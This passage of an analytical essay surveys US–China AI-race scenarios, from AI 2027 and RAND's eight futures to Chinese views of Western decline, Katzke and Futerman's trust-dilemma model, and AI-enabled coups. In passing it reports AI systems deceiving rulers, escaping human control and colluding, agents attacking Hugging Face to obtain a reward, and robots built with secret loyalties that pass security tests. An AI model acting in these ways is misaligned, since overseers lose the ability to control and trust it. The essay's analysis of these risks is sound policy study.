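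The AI Futures Project has also described the future it would prefer. Its *AI 2040* (July 2026) sets out "Plan A", which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction", in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explains the terms in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The two governments locate an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips, move them to data centres that both can inspect, and raise the limits on AI's abilities together. China has a reason to accept because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. Its government stays in place, and its leader still makes the day-to-day decisions even after aligned AIs take control of the nuclear weapons.

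China wanted a mutual slowdown in *AI 2027* too, but America passed up the chance. Beijing also has a reason to distrust the new proposal, because in the earlier story the Americans used a chip treaty to bring down the Chinese Communist Party. Plan A tries to address this by having each side send its own inspectors to the other's chip factories and data centres. The governments would also sign before superintelligence exists, when human experts have a better chance of understanding what they are inspecting.

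### How Chinese media covered the story

*AI 2027* reached millions of readers, including US Vice President Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo. People who read about it only in Chinese may never have learned of the coup. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines nine articles, videos and discussions, mostly from 4 to 7 April 2025, just after the scenario came out. Many left out China's part in the story. An article on two major news sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, gave a timeline that omitted all the events in China. A video on Bilibili, a site similar to YouTube, included most of the early events in China but skipped the protests of 2030. One blogger's post, which had 24 views after nearly two weeks, was more faithful and included the theft of American models and the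 deal with the Chinese AI, but labelled the story science fiction.

The government does not seem to have ordered these cuts. People in China could open the *AI 2027* website without special software, and the study suggests that the writers censored themselves. It also notes that state censors focus on material that could bring crowds onto the streets, and most of these posts had tiny audiences.

The exception was a thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, with about 155,000 views. Many commenters complained of an anti-China bias, and some suspected that the authors wanted to influence American policy. A few responded by urging their government to take a harder line towards the United States or to "reunite with Taiwan". The thread suggests that a story in which America brings democracy to China can strike Chinese readers as hostile, even when its authors don't recommend that outcome, though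 nine items from a few days reveal little about what Chinese officials think.

### RAND's eight futures

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, RAND, July 2025) sorts possible futures into eight scenarios along two axes. The first axis is whether AGI development is centralised, with a single country or small coalition clearly ahead, or decentralised, with many actors developing AGI at about the same time. The second is who benefits: the United States, its adversaries, neither of them, or nobody because development stops.

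Pavel and colleagues drafted scenarios from existing studies and tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and foreign policy thinkers, including former policymakers. The interviewees generally disliked the simple question of whether America would "win" or "lose", and expected mixed results. The researchers chose the eight final scenarios that would change the world most, even if they are unlikely, because governments may need to prepare for a small chance of catastrophe. They do not offer any of the eight as a prediction, and they warn that their interviewees were mainly AI experts, who may have put too much weight on the technology.

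America dominates in "The New '90s". AI is better at finding weaknesses in computer systems than at repairing them, so the US government decides the technology is too dangerous to spread widely and takes direct control of its development. The government works closely with American companies, which build huge data centres and produce ever better chips. Good policy limits the disruption at home. Other countries get AGI more than a year later and take years longer to put it to use. China may lag because export controls kept chips from it, because better security stopped it from stealing American models, or because its researchers failed to find a method that needs less compute. American AGI speeds up research in materials, biology and manufacturing, making the country richer and its armed forces stronger. Washington then decides who else may use the best AI and on what terms.

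This scenario requires a longer lead than the United States seems to have now, and it assumes that America can manage with little help from other countries. But in another scenario, the RAND researchers point out that the United States cannot keep chips from its adversaries without its allies' cooperation. They suggest America's position after the Cold War and Britain's early lead in the Industrial Revolution as historical comparisons, but admit that these are weak.

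China dominates in "Authoritarian Advantage", mainly because it puts AGI to use faster. Automated surveillance lets the government identify dissidents with almost perfect accuracy, and robots replace low-skilled workers. China gains influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering countries there surveillance systems, infrastructure and shared compute. The United States suffers from disinformation, mass unemployment and unrest, which leave its government with less money and attention for the rest of the world. It tries to end its dependence on Chinese factories by adopting protectionist policies and bringing production home, but both raise costs, slow growth and strain relations with allies that trade heavily with China.

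The scenario assumes that AGI would fix old weaknesses of authoritarian rule. Central planners could process far more information than Soviet officials could. Dictators, whose subordinates often tell them what they want to hear, could get honest advice from a machine. Democracies would adopt AGI more slowly because of privacy laws, civil liberties and public consultation. The researchers note that many people in the West had similar fears about Soviet planning, and that those fears proved unfounded.

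The other six scenarios are:

- **Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads:** several countries develop AGI, but the United States and its allies adopt it faster and restrict their rivals' access to chips.
- **Cold War 2:** China and the United States develop roughly equal AGI, which removes America's economic and military edge and raises the risk of war.
- **The Wild Frontier:** AGI becomes so cheap that companies, criminals and political radicals all have it, and governments everywhere lose power.
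- **The Corked Bottle:** after a serious AI accident, both countries sign a treaty to restrict AGI but secretly keep working on it.
- **The AGI Coup:** AI systems escape human control, cooperate with one another and become the dominant power.
- **Mushroom Cloud Computing:** China fears that it will fall behind for good and takes drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan.

### What happens to the loser

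*AI 2027* ends with the losing side's government overthrown, but in RAND's two scenarios of dominance the loser only becomes weaker. In "The New '90s", whose name recalls the decade after the Soviet Union broke up, China is too weak to challenge American leadership, but the scenario does not describe the Communist Party losing power or China liberalising. In "Authoritarian Advantage", the United States has a poor economy, angry citizens and fewer reliable allies, but it keeps its constitution, and China does not try to impose its political system on it.

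RAND's account of an American victory also leaves out China's reaction. The AI Futures Project expects a race to superintelligence to end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender", because the other side will see the leader's advantage coming. In "The New '90s", China seems to surrender without deciding to. China responds violently to a similar American lead in a separate RAND scenario, "Mushroom Cloud Computing", but RAND doesn't explain why Beijing would choose one course over the other.

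The two works disagree most directly about whether an autocrat could trust his AI. In "Authoritarian Advantage", Pavel and colleagues describe AGI as "inherently loyal and presumably truthful", which makes the regime more stable. In *AI 2027*, the party loses power because it trusts an AI that is lying to it. Being behind in the race contributes to its fall, because DeepCent is too rushed to align its AI properly and the Chinese AI has a stronger partner to bargain with. But a party with a loyal AI could stay in power even if it lost the race, and a disloyal AI could still lead to the overthrow of a government that won.

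## What a Chinese lead would mean

Many Americans expect a Chinese victory to be worse than RAND's "Authoritarian Advantage" scenario, which leaves the US constitution in place. The investor Marc Andreessen warns of a "much darker Chinese vision" displacing the American way of life, and Senator Ted Cruz warns of AI as "a tool for global surveillance and control". In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery collects such statements and finds three separate fears in them: that China might take over the American government, that it might become so rich and admired that other countries copy its institutions, and that it might use AI to make its own government impossible to overthrow.

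The last of these is the easiest to believe, because the Communist Party already wants to stay in power.

### Party rule without human enforcers

Amodei thinks AI would end the kind of disobedience the Chinese army saw in May 1989, when Xu Qinxian, the general commanding the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The party replaced him and the army went in about two weeks later, so his refusal achieved little. If many officers had refused, the government might have fallen. A government with armed drones would need far fewer officers. According to *Shooting the Suns* in The Ideas Letter, Chinese leaders also concluded from 1989 and the Soviet collapse that they had to detect grievances early. AI that can read what everyone writes would help them do that.

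Some Chinese scholars look forward to part of this change. Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who has frequent contact with officials, expects AI to make corruption easy to detect once every payment is tied to a real name. In his April 2025 speech *China's AI Moment*, he also predicted that civil servants would use AI models to learn directly what the leadership wants, which could end the long struggle between China's rulers and their bureaucrats. Di welcomes this, but officials who delay or quietly ignore orders have been one of the few limits on a Chinese leader's power.

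It is less clear that daily life would become more repressive. A government that nobody could overthrow would have less to fear from criticism, and might punish only violence. But authoritarian governments have seldom relaxed just because they felt secure, and freedom of speech is worth less when it can't change anything. Persecuted minorities such as the Uyghurs would be in the worst position, since no foreign government would be strong enough to pressure Beijing.

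RAND's scenario assumes that AGI would give central planners better information, which might prevent some economic disasters. During the Great Leap Forward of 1958–62, tens of millions of people starved, partly because local officials reported harvests that did not exist. But accurate information would not stop a leader from choosing a disastrous policy, and nobody could remove him afterwards.

People might therefore live fairly well under a Communist Party that ruled forever. A deeper worry is that its mistakes would become permanent. Over the past few centuries many societies came to condemn slavery and give women equal rights, usually after long public arguments that the authorities disliked. A world led by one party would have fewer such arguments and could miss improvements nobody has thought of yet. This is an objection to one-party rule, not to Chinese culture, which Taiwan shows is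 compatible with democracy. It also applies to an American victory that left a president or a few executives in control of superintelligence. How much worse a Chinese victory would be depends on whether American institutions could still restrain whoever controlled the AI.

### Would the party keep control of its AI?

If the greatest danger is that AI escapes human control, a Chinese lead would probably be riskier than an American one. China is behind, so any lead it took would probably be too small for it to risk slowing down for safety. Western researchers have also done most of the work on aligning AI.

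But the Communist Party tolerates no rival centre of power, and an AI that stopped obeying would be one. The Party therefore has a selfish reason to shut such a system down, and it has more authority over companies than an American president has. It has also put other goals ahead of speed. *China's AI Strategy* (Di, September 2025) cites Beijing's rejection of the weakened chips that Nvidia was allowed to sell to China, which the government turned down because it wanted a domestic supply, even though Chinese developers were short of compute.

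A strong motive is not enough if bad news never reaches the top. Soviet officials hid faults in their reactors before the Chernobyl disaster, and Chinese officials under pressure to win a race might hide faults in a model. A Chinese engineer who found a danger would have to report it privately to superiors, since going public could mean prison. An American engineer could go to the press or Congress, though perhaps only after the dangerous system was running. Neither country's way of handling such warnings has been through a real test.

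### How far Beijing's aims reach

Panickssery thinks a China that was secure at home would still leave other countries alone, judging by its record. China has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea, while the United States has more than 700 bases and many allies. China spends 1.7% of its national income on its armed forces, half the American share. It promises never to use nuclear weapons first. It has settled most of its border disputes in central and southeast Asia by compromise, often taking the smaller part of the territory, although its dispute with India continues. Panickssery also quotes Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, who thought Americans felt obliged to spread their values while China "does not proselytize".

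Panickssery overstates the history by claiming that China has never attacked a country it did not border or covertly tried to overthrow a foreign government. The Mongol-ruled Yuan dynasty invaded Japan and Java in the thirteenth century, and Mao Zedong's government armed communist rebels in Burma and Thailand. China's conduct since Mao's death in 1976 fits the argument better.

It also fits what Chinese leaders say. The party wants others to admire its example, but says it will not force them to follow it. In December 2017 Xi Jinping told a meeting of foreign political parties in Beijing that China would neither import foreign models nor export its own. "We will not ask other countries to copy the Chinese practice," he said, according to the Belt and Road Portal's *Xi calls on world political parties to build community with shared future*. He also offered to bring 15,000 members of foreign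 parties to China for exchanges. By 2023 he was saying that China's success gave developing countries "new hope and a new choice".

A Chinese lead in AI could be bad for democracy. Jessica Chen Weiss, an American political scientist who studies Chinese foreign policy, has argued that Beijing mainly wants a world in which its own form of government is safe. If it succeeded, other autocrats would face less pressure over how they treat their people, even if China never asked them to change anything.

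Di makes the more ambitious prediction that people will absorb values from the AI models they consult, so he calls the competition to sell models "a contest for dominance over global political ideology". His main example is a Chinese entrepreneur who has Western writers move the settings of popular short dramas, about billionaires who fall in love with ordinary women, from Shenzhen to Los Angeles or Paris. Viewers may get hooked, but they would learn little about Chinese politics. Other Chinese scholars fear influence in the opposite direction. Sinification's *Sinicising AI* explains Zheng Yongnian's argument that AI could draw China into Western ways of thinking unless the country builds its own social science.

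American scholars of Chinese strategy disagree about how ambitious Beijing is. Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, wrote in 2020 that Chinese leaders' belief in American decline was leading them to expand their influence beyond Asia and challenge the foundations of the American-led order. In 2025 David Kang and colleagues wrote that China had no grand ambition to lead the world, or even its region. In *Occidental Fall*, a study published in February 2026, Czin and Matthias agree with parts of both accounts. They think Xi's "Global Initiatives" on security, development and governance are far too grand for a country without global ambitions. But the initiatives have had little substance so far, and until late 2025 China mostly reacted to what Washington did.

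Official statements can support either side of the debate over whether China seeks global dominance. The party's stated goal is for China to become "a global leader" in national strength and international influence, which does not necessarily mean ruling other countries. FIIA's *Xi Jinping thought and China's future foreign policy* reads the goal as a call to Chinese citizens that also has international aims. In 2020 the US State Department quoted a translated speech in which Xi spoke of a future where China would "have the dominant position", and linked it to a plan for global hegemony. In CSIS's *Translation Matters*, Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard University objected to drawing so large a conclusion from the translation. The Chinese scholar Yan Xuetong was more direct in 2021, when he wrote that China's new role "cannot be reconciled" with American hegemony, as MEMRI (2021) reported.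 Even that is a demand for an end to American dominance, which China could achieve without replacing the United States.

### Would more power bring wider aims?

China may be restrained only because its power is limited, as Panickssery concedes with a comparison to the United States. In 1895 a European might have dismissed American industrialisation because the country had almost no army and had barely left its own continent. Three years later the United States defeated Spain and took the Philippines, Puerto Rico and Guam. By 1918 it had two million soldiers in Europe and was helping to decide which empires would survive.

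One country's history doesn't prove a rule, and China has not fought a major war since 1979, even though it has had the world's second-largest economy since 2010. But the United States expanded against a weak Spain, while China has American forces and allies along its coast. Nobody has seen how the Communist Party would behave without that obstacle, which a decisive strategic advantage would remove. One reader of Panickssery's essay replied that a China with a monopoly on superintelligence would "obviously" take over the world if doing so were easy, nearly free and almost certain to work. The same could be said of the United States, which already often intervenes far from home.

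The question is more urgent for Taiwan because Beijing regards the island as part of China. Beijing's promises not to interfere in other countries therefore don't cover Taiwan, which would be at risk even if China's aims were only regional. Czin and Matthias describe how China came close to causing a crisis when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited in 2022, and afterwards kept up a larger military presence around the island. With a large lead in AI, Beijing might expect an invasion to succeed, or expect Taiwan to give in without one. Noema's *After The AI Revolution* calls fears of an attack on Taiwan's chip factories "likely far-fetched" because the US and China want different things from AI, but Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than the competition over chips and would remain without it.

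China's other neighbours have more to fear from economic pressure. In October 2025, Beijing announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. This was a response to a new American export rule, and Czin and Matthias see it as a shift from defence to offence. A country that controlled the best AI could threaten to cut off access to it in the same way.

### "The East is rising and the West is declining"

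Chinese leaders have their own account of how the rivalry will end, and AI has only a small part in it. Its slogan is "the East is rising and the West is declining". Global Voices' *Chinese President Xi Jinping's prediction of a rising East* (2025) says Xi introduced the phrase in 2020, although Shi, in *China says East rising and West declining*, traces it to 2014. Xi used it in a February 2023 speech to new members of the party's Central Committee, and *Qiushi* printed the speech in January 2025. Czin and Matthias consider the speech the most authoritative public evidence that the leadership believes in Western decline.

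The Marxist theorist Xin Xiangyang explains the idea at length in *Chinese Modernization and the "Rise of the East"*. By the "East" he means the developing countries, led by China, and by the "West" he means the G7 group of rich democracies and the countries that follow them. He argues that capitalism's own contradictions are bringing the West down, as financial companies take wealth from poorer countries while inequality and political conflict grow at home. He expects the decline to take a long time, with temporary recoveries, and describes the West as "in decline but not yet dead". China's part is to modernise by 2035, which by his count would raise the share of humanity living in modernised countries from about an eighth to 30%.

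A version of the argument in China Daily in January 2026 relies on growth rates rather than Marxism. If China keeps growing at 5% a year, its economy will double in 14 years, while an American economy growing at 2% will take 35. The conclusion depends on both rates lasting for decades, and China's has been falling.

These predictions are hard to disprove. Chinese commentators see an anxious power clinging to its position when Washington builds alliances and restricts exports, but they also see decline when it abandons allies and leaves international bodies. Czin and Matthias compare them to a doctor who gives the same diagnosis whatever the symptoms. The belief in American decline is useful to the party, which can present American disorder as proof that its own system works.

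Belief in American decline has mostly made Chinese policy more patient. If waiting favors China, it has little reason to provoke a country that is still powerful and might lash out. In 2024, China's foreign ministry responded to a question about American decline by saying that "China will not gamble on the United States losing".

### Wang Huning's America

Readers looking for a Chinese prediction of American collapse often turn to *America Against America*, which Wang Huning published in 1991 after travelling through the United States. Wang was then an academic and now sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Chinese Communist Party's highest body. Two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, a Chinese provincial library made *America Against America* its book of the day, according to the London Review of Books' *Against America*.

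Wang's book (1991) is more admiring of America than its reputation suggests. In the opening section, *Uncertainty Created by America*, he marvels at the cars, telephones and computers, and asks whether socialism can defeat capitalism when socialist economies have done worse. In the famous last chapter, he lists crime, drugs and racial conflict, and doubts that such a divided society can compete with a rising Asian power. He meant Japan, whose economy stagnated soon afterwards.

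In a chapter translated by the Center for Strategic Translation as *The Space Shuttle Misdirection*, Wang writes that to overtake the Americans, a country must "surpass them in science and technology", but that technology is not enough without the right cultural, psychological and social conditions. He also thought technology kept American society in order. According to The Scholar's Stage's *American Nightmares*, he reasoned that people who resent political commands will still follow a machine's instructions, and that work organised around machines gives each person a fixed place but also leaves them isolated and lonely. By this reasoning, better technology could make Americans both unhappier and easier to govern.

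### Does anyone in China expect AI to bring America down?

In 2018 Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua University, predicted in *AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism* that AI in the hands of the market would create an oligopoly of "data billionaires" and leave huge numbers of people without work. He suggested that China's socialist market economy could avoid this. A Chinese article translated in ICS Translations' *AI has more than one side!* (2024) also argues that only socialism can cope with AI. If they are right, AI would transform the United States whether or not China led the race, and if the United States led, it might suffer first.

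Di expects trouble in both countries. He thinks AI will destroy jobs without creating many new ones, and will divide people into those who control it and those it controls. Governments would then give the most to the groups they feared most. He expects China's AI to replace science and engineering graduates in particular. He thinks the country whose institutions adapt fastest would win. In Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong similarly suggests that resilience may matter more than breakthroughs.

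Di also predicts that America's AI boom will end in a crash between 2026 and 2030, and that its companies may never reach superintelligence. He wrote this in 2025, and his doubts about the technology look weaker now that AI agents do much of the engineering behind new models. Meanwhile, he wants China to win over the six billion people who live in neither country by selling them cheap AI, "even at a loss if necessary". A crash would cost American investors a lot of money, but Di does not predict that it would bring down the US constitution.

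These writers expect China to outlast a United States that is weakening for reasons other than a Chinese lead in AI. None of them expects the country to break up, or describes how such a lead would overthrow its government. Waiting therefore makes sense for China only as long as the American decline continues. If Chinese leaders came to believe that superintelligence could reverse that decline, and that the United States would build it first, they would have much less reason to be patient.

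## The case that nobody can win, or should try

The Chinese writers who expect America to decline see little need to hurry. A group of mostly Western critics also wants both countries to hold back, but because they doubt that victory in a race to superintelligence would be worth having.

Some skeptics doubt that a lead in AI would become dominance. According to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even from a superintelligent enemy. Others warn that a serious bid for dominance would start a war, because a nuclear-armed rival might attack before it could be disarmed. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes this argument most forcefully. A third objection is that even if a country peacefully developed a superintelligence that could defeat any army, it might lose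 control of the AI, or a few people might use the AI to take control of the country.

Some of these objections conflict. If Fearon is right about the limits of superintelligence, an AI that escaped its makers would also be less dangerous. A critic can say that racing is pointless if AI stays weak and disastrous if it becomes strong, but racing can't be both. The third objection is aimed at people such as Aschenbrenner, who already believe that AI will be strong enough to settle the rivalry.

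### Strong enough to win, strong enough to escape

In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy a suicide race. Unlike in an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser, in a suicide race both sides lose as soon as either reaches the finish. He expects this because he thinks people will learn to build AGI before they learn to control it. He argues that companies mostly train their models not to say bad things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. Tegmark expects an "eternal 1984" with a machine as Big Brother, rather than the "eternal 1991" Amodei hopes for.

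Tegmark wrote this in 2024, and there is now more evidence of AI misbehaving. Rendall and colleagues cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a case of AI systems knowingly breaking rules to get a reward. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from superintelligent. The attack shows that the problem exists in current systems, but it is weaker evidence about whether researchers can solve it in time.

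Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions made by people who want to race: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. They argue that these assumptions make the race more dangerous for the state that wins it. Their argument doesn't require an estimate of how likely a loss of control is.

An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of its own country, so losing control of it would be as bad as losing a war. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which stays where it is until someone launches it, the AI would have to act without waiting for human orders, because much of its military value would come from doing so.

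A lead in AI is most likely to become decisive if AI improves extremely fast, because slower progress would give other countries time to copy the advances or interfere. But extremely fast progress would also leave researchers the least time to find new methods of control, just when methods that worked on weaker systems are most likely to fail. A race makes this worse by drawing people and computers away from safety research.

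This is a strong argument against the kind of victory in *AI 2027*, where American researchers learn to align superintelligence within months while racing to regain their lead. It is weaker against a slower route, in which a country might gain a military advantage from many specialised systems, such as one that tracks submarines and another that designs interceptors, without building any AI able to act against it. Even an AI that could overthrow a government wouldn't necessarily do so. Every country with an army already lives with that risk, but states have had centuries to learn how to keep armies loyal and have no experience of doing this with a superintelligence.

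### When holding back makes sense

Many supporters of racing agree that it is dangerous but think it is unavoidable. They see the rivalry as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the two countries face a *trust dilemma*, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does.

They illustrate this with made-up scores. If both countries hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. A country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is one ninth, so the United States should hold back if it sees even a 12% chance that China will too. Inspections therefore would not have to be perfect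 to make an agreement worthwhile.

The result depends heavily on the score for racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, the United States would need to be at least 50% sure that China would not race. If it were above 10, racing would be better whatever China did, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. Katzke and Futerman set the score low because they expect a lone racer to face war, loss of control or a breakdown of its own political system. Someone who thinks America could win safely would set it much higher, and the model can't settle which score is right.

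Their own example shows how a government might still decide to race. Suppose American leaders are about to build superintelligence and see a 10% chance of losing control of it, but a 20% chance that China will build it if they stop. If they think Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, they will go ahead, because 10% is the smaller risk.

Few people would treat Chinese dominance and AI escaping human control as equally bad, though. If China also had a 10% chance of losing control, going ahead would make sense only for leaders who thought Chinese dominance was at least 44% as bad as AI escaping human control. The calculation also leaves out the risks of war and a domestic coup, and its result would change if an American sprint caused China to speed up.

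People have disagreed about such trade-offs before. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Some Americans took the opposite view during the Cold War, saying they were "better dead than Red". Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that this second view could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

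An early reader of Tegmark's essay thought the crux was whether AI escaping control is more likely than permanent authoritarian rule. The reader guessed that Amodei considers permanent authoritarian rule the more likely outcome if nobody acts to prevent it, which would explain why he and Tegmark reach opposite conclusions from similar fears.

### Two ways to avoid a race

Katzke and Futerman want a treaty against developing superintelligence. Arms control often fails because inspectors need to see enough to detect cheating, but a state that shows them too much reveals its military secrets. The problem is worst for technologies that armies and civilians use in the same way, as with most AI. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to police, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and that countries could keep separate from their military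 computers.

That separation may be hard to maintain. AI agents now help build new models, so a data centre built to serve customers could also speed up work on the next model. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far less compute. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A treaty might therefore work for some years and then need replacing.

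Tegmark proposes that each country set safety standards for AI in its own interest, as it already does for medicines and aircraft. This could start without a treaty. Companies could sell "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, but could not build AGI until they had quantified the risk and shown it was acceptably low. He notes that regulators expect a jet engine's chance of failure to be below 0.0001% per hour. Once the United States and China had such rules, both would have a reason to press other countries to adopt them.

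Nobody yet knows how to calculate a comparable figure for AI, and regulators would have to decide whether an agent that does research on its own still counts as a tool. Tegmark also wrote that, for now, AGI would add little to what tool AI can provide. Companies that earn money from increasingly capable agents would disagree. Another reader replied that the way to avoid losing may be to reach an agreement, which requires more than one side withdrawing from the race.

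### Would a victorious democracy stay one?

Even if the winning country kept control of its AI, someone there would have to give it orders. Katzke and Futerman point out that an advantage over foreign armies is also an advantage over everyone at home. If the United States won, whether it remained a democracy would depend on the goodwill of the company, official or general in charge of the system.

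*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, explains how such a person might take over. Amodei fears that China's leaders will no longer need obedient soldiers and officials. Davidson and colleagues think the same could happen in an established democracy, where a coup can now fail if enough soldiers and officials refuse to take part.

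A president or general could replace people with AI systems that obey only him. A government might do this openly, perhaps because robot soldiers are cheaper or react faster, and citizens might not notice the danger until the replacement was far along. The builders of an AI system could also give it a secret loyalty. Military robots with such a loyalty might pass every security test and still turn on the government once deployed. A few insiders could also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use its skill in planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power step by step.

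Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a shorter account of the report, identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the most likely plotters. Some of them could seize power without sending troops into the capital. In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025), Davidson also described private groups that build their own robot forces, and elected leaders who use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. An elected leader might be the hardest to stop, because each step could look legal and the orders would come from the person entitled to give them.

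The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and remained a democracy. This is some evidence that a country can hold overwhelming power without using it against its own people, but the precedent is weaker for AI. An atomic bomb is useless for arresting judges or controlling a crowd, and building and delivering one took many people. AI could be useful against domestic opponents and could require far fewer people.

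A race would make a coup easier. Katzke and Futerman expect a country in a hurry to develop superintelligence in secret, without public debate. It might also put its best researchers and most of its chips in one project. The president does this in *AI 2027*, and the government comes close in RAND's "The New '90s". Davidson and colleagues instead recommend that AI developers share their best systems with several independent groups, and that governments buy AI for critical work from more than one company. Combining the American laboratories could therefore extend the country's lead while removing one of its main protections against a coup.

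Some precautions would barely slow AI development. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to check AI systems for secret loyalties. A country racing to build AI should want these checks too, because they might also uncover foreign sabotage. Clear rules about who may use a model, and for what, need not delay its development either.

Deciding whom the AI should obey is harder. Katzke and Futerman say that superintelligence would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, just as a good soldier refuses an illegal order. But people worried about losing control want an AI that humans can always correct or shut down. If the AI can refuse the president, someone has to decide when, and a court might take months to rule on something the AI does in seconds. An AI that can't refuse may let the president act without anyone else's consent.

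Democracy could also weaken without a coup. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) examines whether AGI could concentrate the world's economy in very few hands and break democratic institutions. Governments depend on their citizens for work and taxes, which gives ordinary people some power over them, but a strike would achieve little in a country where AI did most of the work. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but serious risk, and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and more freedom than people have ever had.

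If China won, the head of its AI project or a general with a loyal robot force might also remove the party's leaders. But China's leadership is already a small group that voters cannot dismiss, so a coup there would replace one such group with another. Americans would lose more from a coup because they could no longer vote their leaders out. Someone who wants the United States to win because it is a democracy therefore has a particular reason to care about how it wins.

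### Paying for victory

A country could also exhaust itself trying to win. In an essay for *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt argue that the United States and China are building a new kind of empire, based on other countries' dependence on their AI. According to Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026), they write that empires seldom fall to outside enemies, and that the cost of defending their possessions more often wears them out. The winner may be the country that can afford the contest, not the one that builds AGI first.

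Ferguson and his co-authors describe a *trilemma*, or choice among three goals that a country can rarely achieve together. As the introduction to a Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), summarises it, a great power may manage two of the following but will struggle to manage all three:

- a lead in technology
- military and political commitments around the world
- generous welfare for its own people

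Britain is their main example. In 1906 it launched *Dreadnought*, a battleship so advanced that it made the rest of the British fleet obsolete and gave Germany a chance to catch up. Britain's naval spending doubled between 1900 and 1914, just as the government was introducing old-age pensions. Two world wars then left it with debts of about 249% of national income, and it gave up its empire while building a welfare state. The United States may face similar pressure. In 2024 it spent about $881 billion on interest, slightly more than the $874 billion for defence. China also relies heavily on debt to pay for its AI.

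Britain lost its position abroad, a narrower loss than the word "fall" suggests. Its old naval advantage had shrunk, but it still had more dreadnoughts than Germany when war began in 1914. It was on the winning side in both world wars and kept its parliamentary government throughout. By this comparison, an overstretched America might leave some of its allies to defend themselves but keep its constitution.

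The economist Andrew Watt objects that Ferguson and his co-authors confuse money with real resources. A government that borrows in its own currency can always make its payments, so debt requires careful policy but is not a "crushing burden". A shortage of engineers, power stations or soldiers is harder to fix by printing money. But printing too much money causes inflation, which can force the same unpopular choices between weapons and pensions.

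The trilemma also depends on how quickly AI pays for itself. Private investors fund most American AI development, so the money does not come directly out of the welfare budget. If superintelligence produced the growth its supporters expect, the United States might afford all three goals. The danger is greatest if AI stays very expensive for many years before it yields much. In a fast intelligence explosion, one side might win before either ran short of money.

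One way out is to give up some commitments. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* makes the case for an American policy that puts "butter over guns" and stops trying to deter wars everywhere. The United States could then spend more on AI and on its own people, but it would give up part of the global position that a lead in AI was supposed to secure.

### If only one side stops

The most common reply to these critics is that refusing to race lets the rival decide what happens. Tegmark has described a camp within AI safety whose members think superintelligence is inevitable, and so would rather their own company or country built it. If superintelligence is inevitable, American restraint could leave the world with the same dangers and a Chinese winner.

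Katzke and Futerman's model partly supports this reply. In a trust dilemma, a country that is sure its rival will race should race too. The disagreement is therefore largely over the factual questions of whether China is racing and whether either side could tell if the other stopped. Rendall and colleagues think China is not yet racing to superintelligence, but that American talk of a race could push it into one. That gives the United States a reason to test China's intentions before committing to a race.

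In June, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign of an agreement between the two governments. He described two barely controlled races, one between the superpowers and one between a handful of companies, restrained only by money and physical limits. The two governments have since begun talks, but a deal between them would have to bind the companies as well. Someone can also doubt that either empire can win without wanting to slow down. In September, Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, ridiculed Amodei's call to pace AI development as a "nonrational decision" made in a rush of public alarm.

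The other main reply, from Aschenbrenner, is that a country well ahead has time to stop and make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues answer that this works only if China lets the United States get that far ahead and Washington then chooses to use its lead to work on safety. They note that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

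Katzke and Futerman think the plan defeats itself, because an American lead that allowed time for a pause would also be long enough to frighten China into attacking. They see only three situations in which China would leave an American project alone. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. It might not know how far the Americans had got, but a project that size would be hard to hide. Or it might believe it could still win, but then the race would be close and the Americans would have no time to pause.

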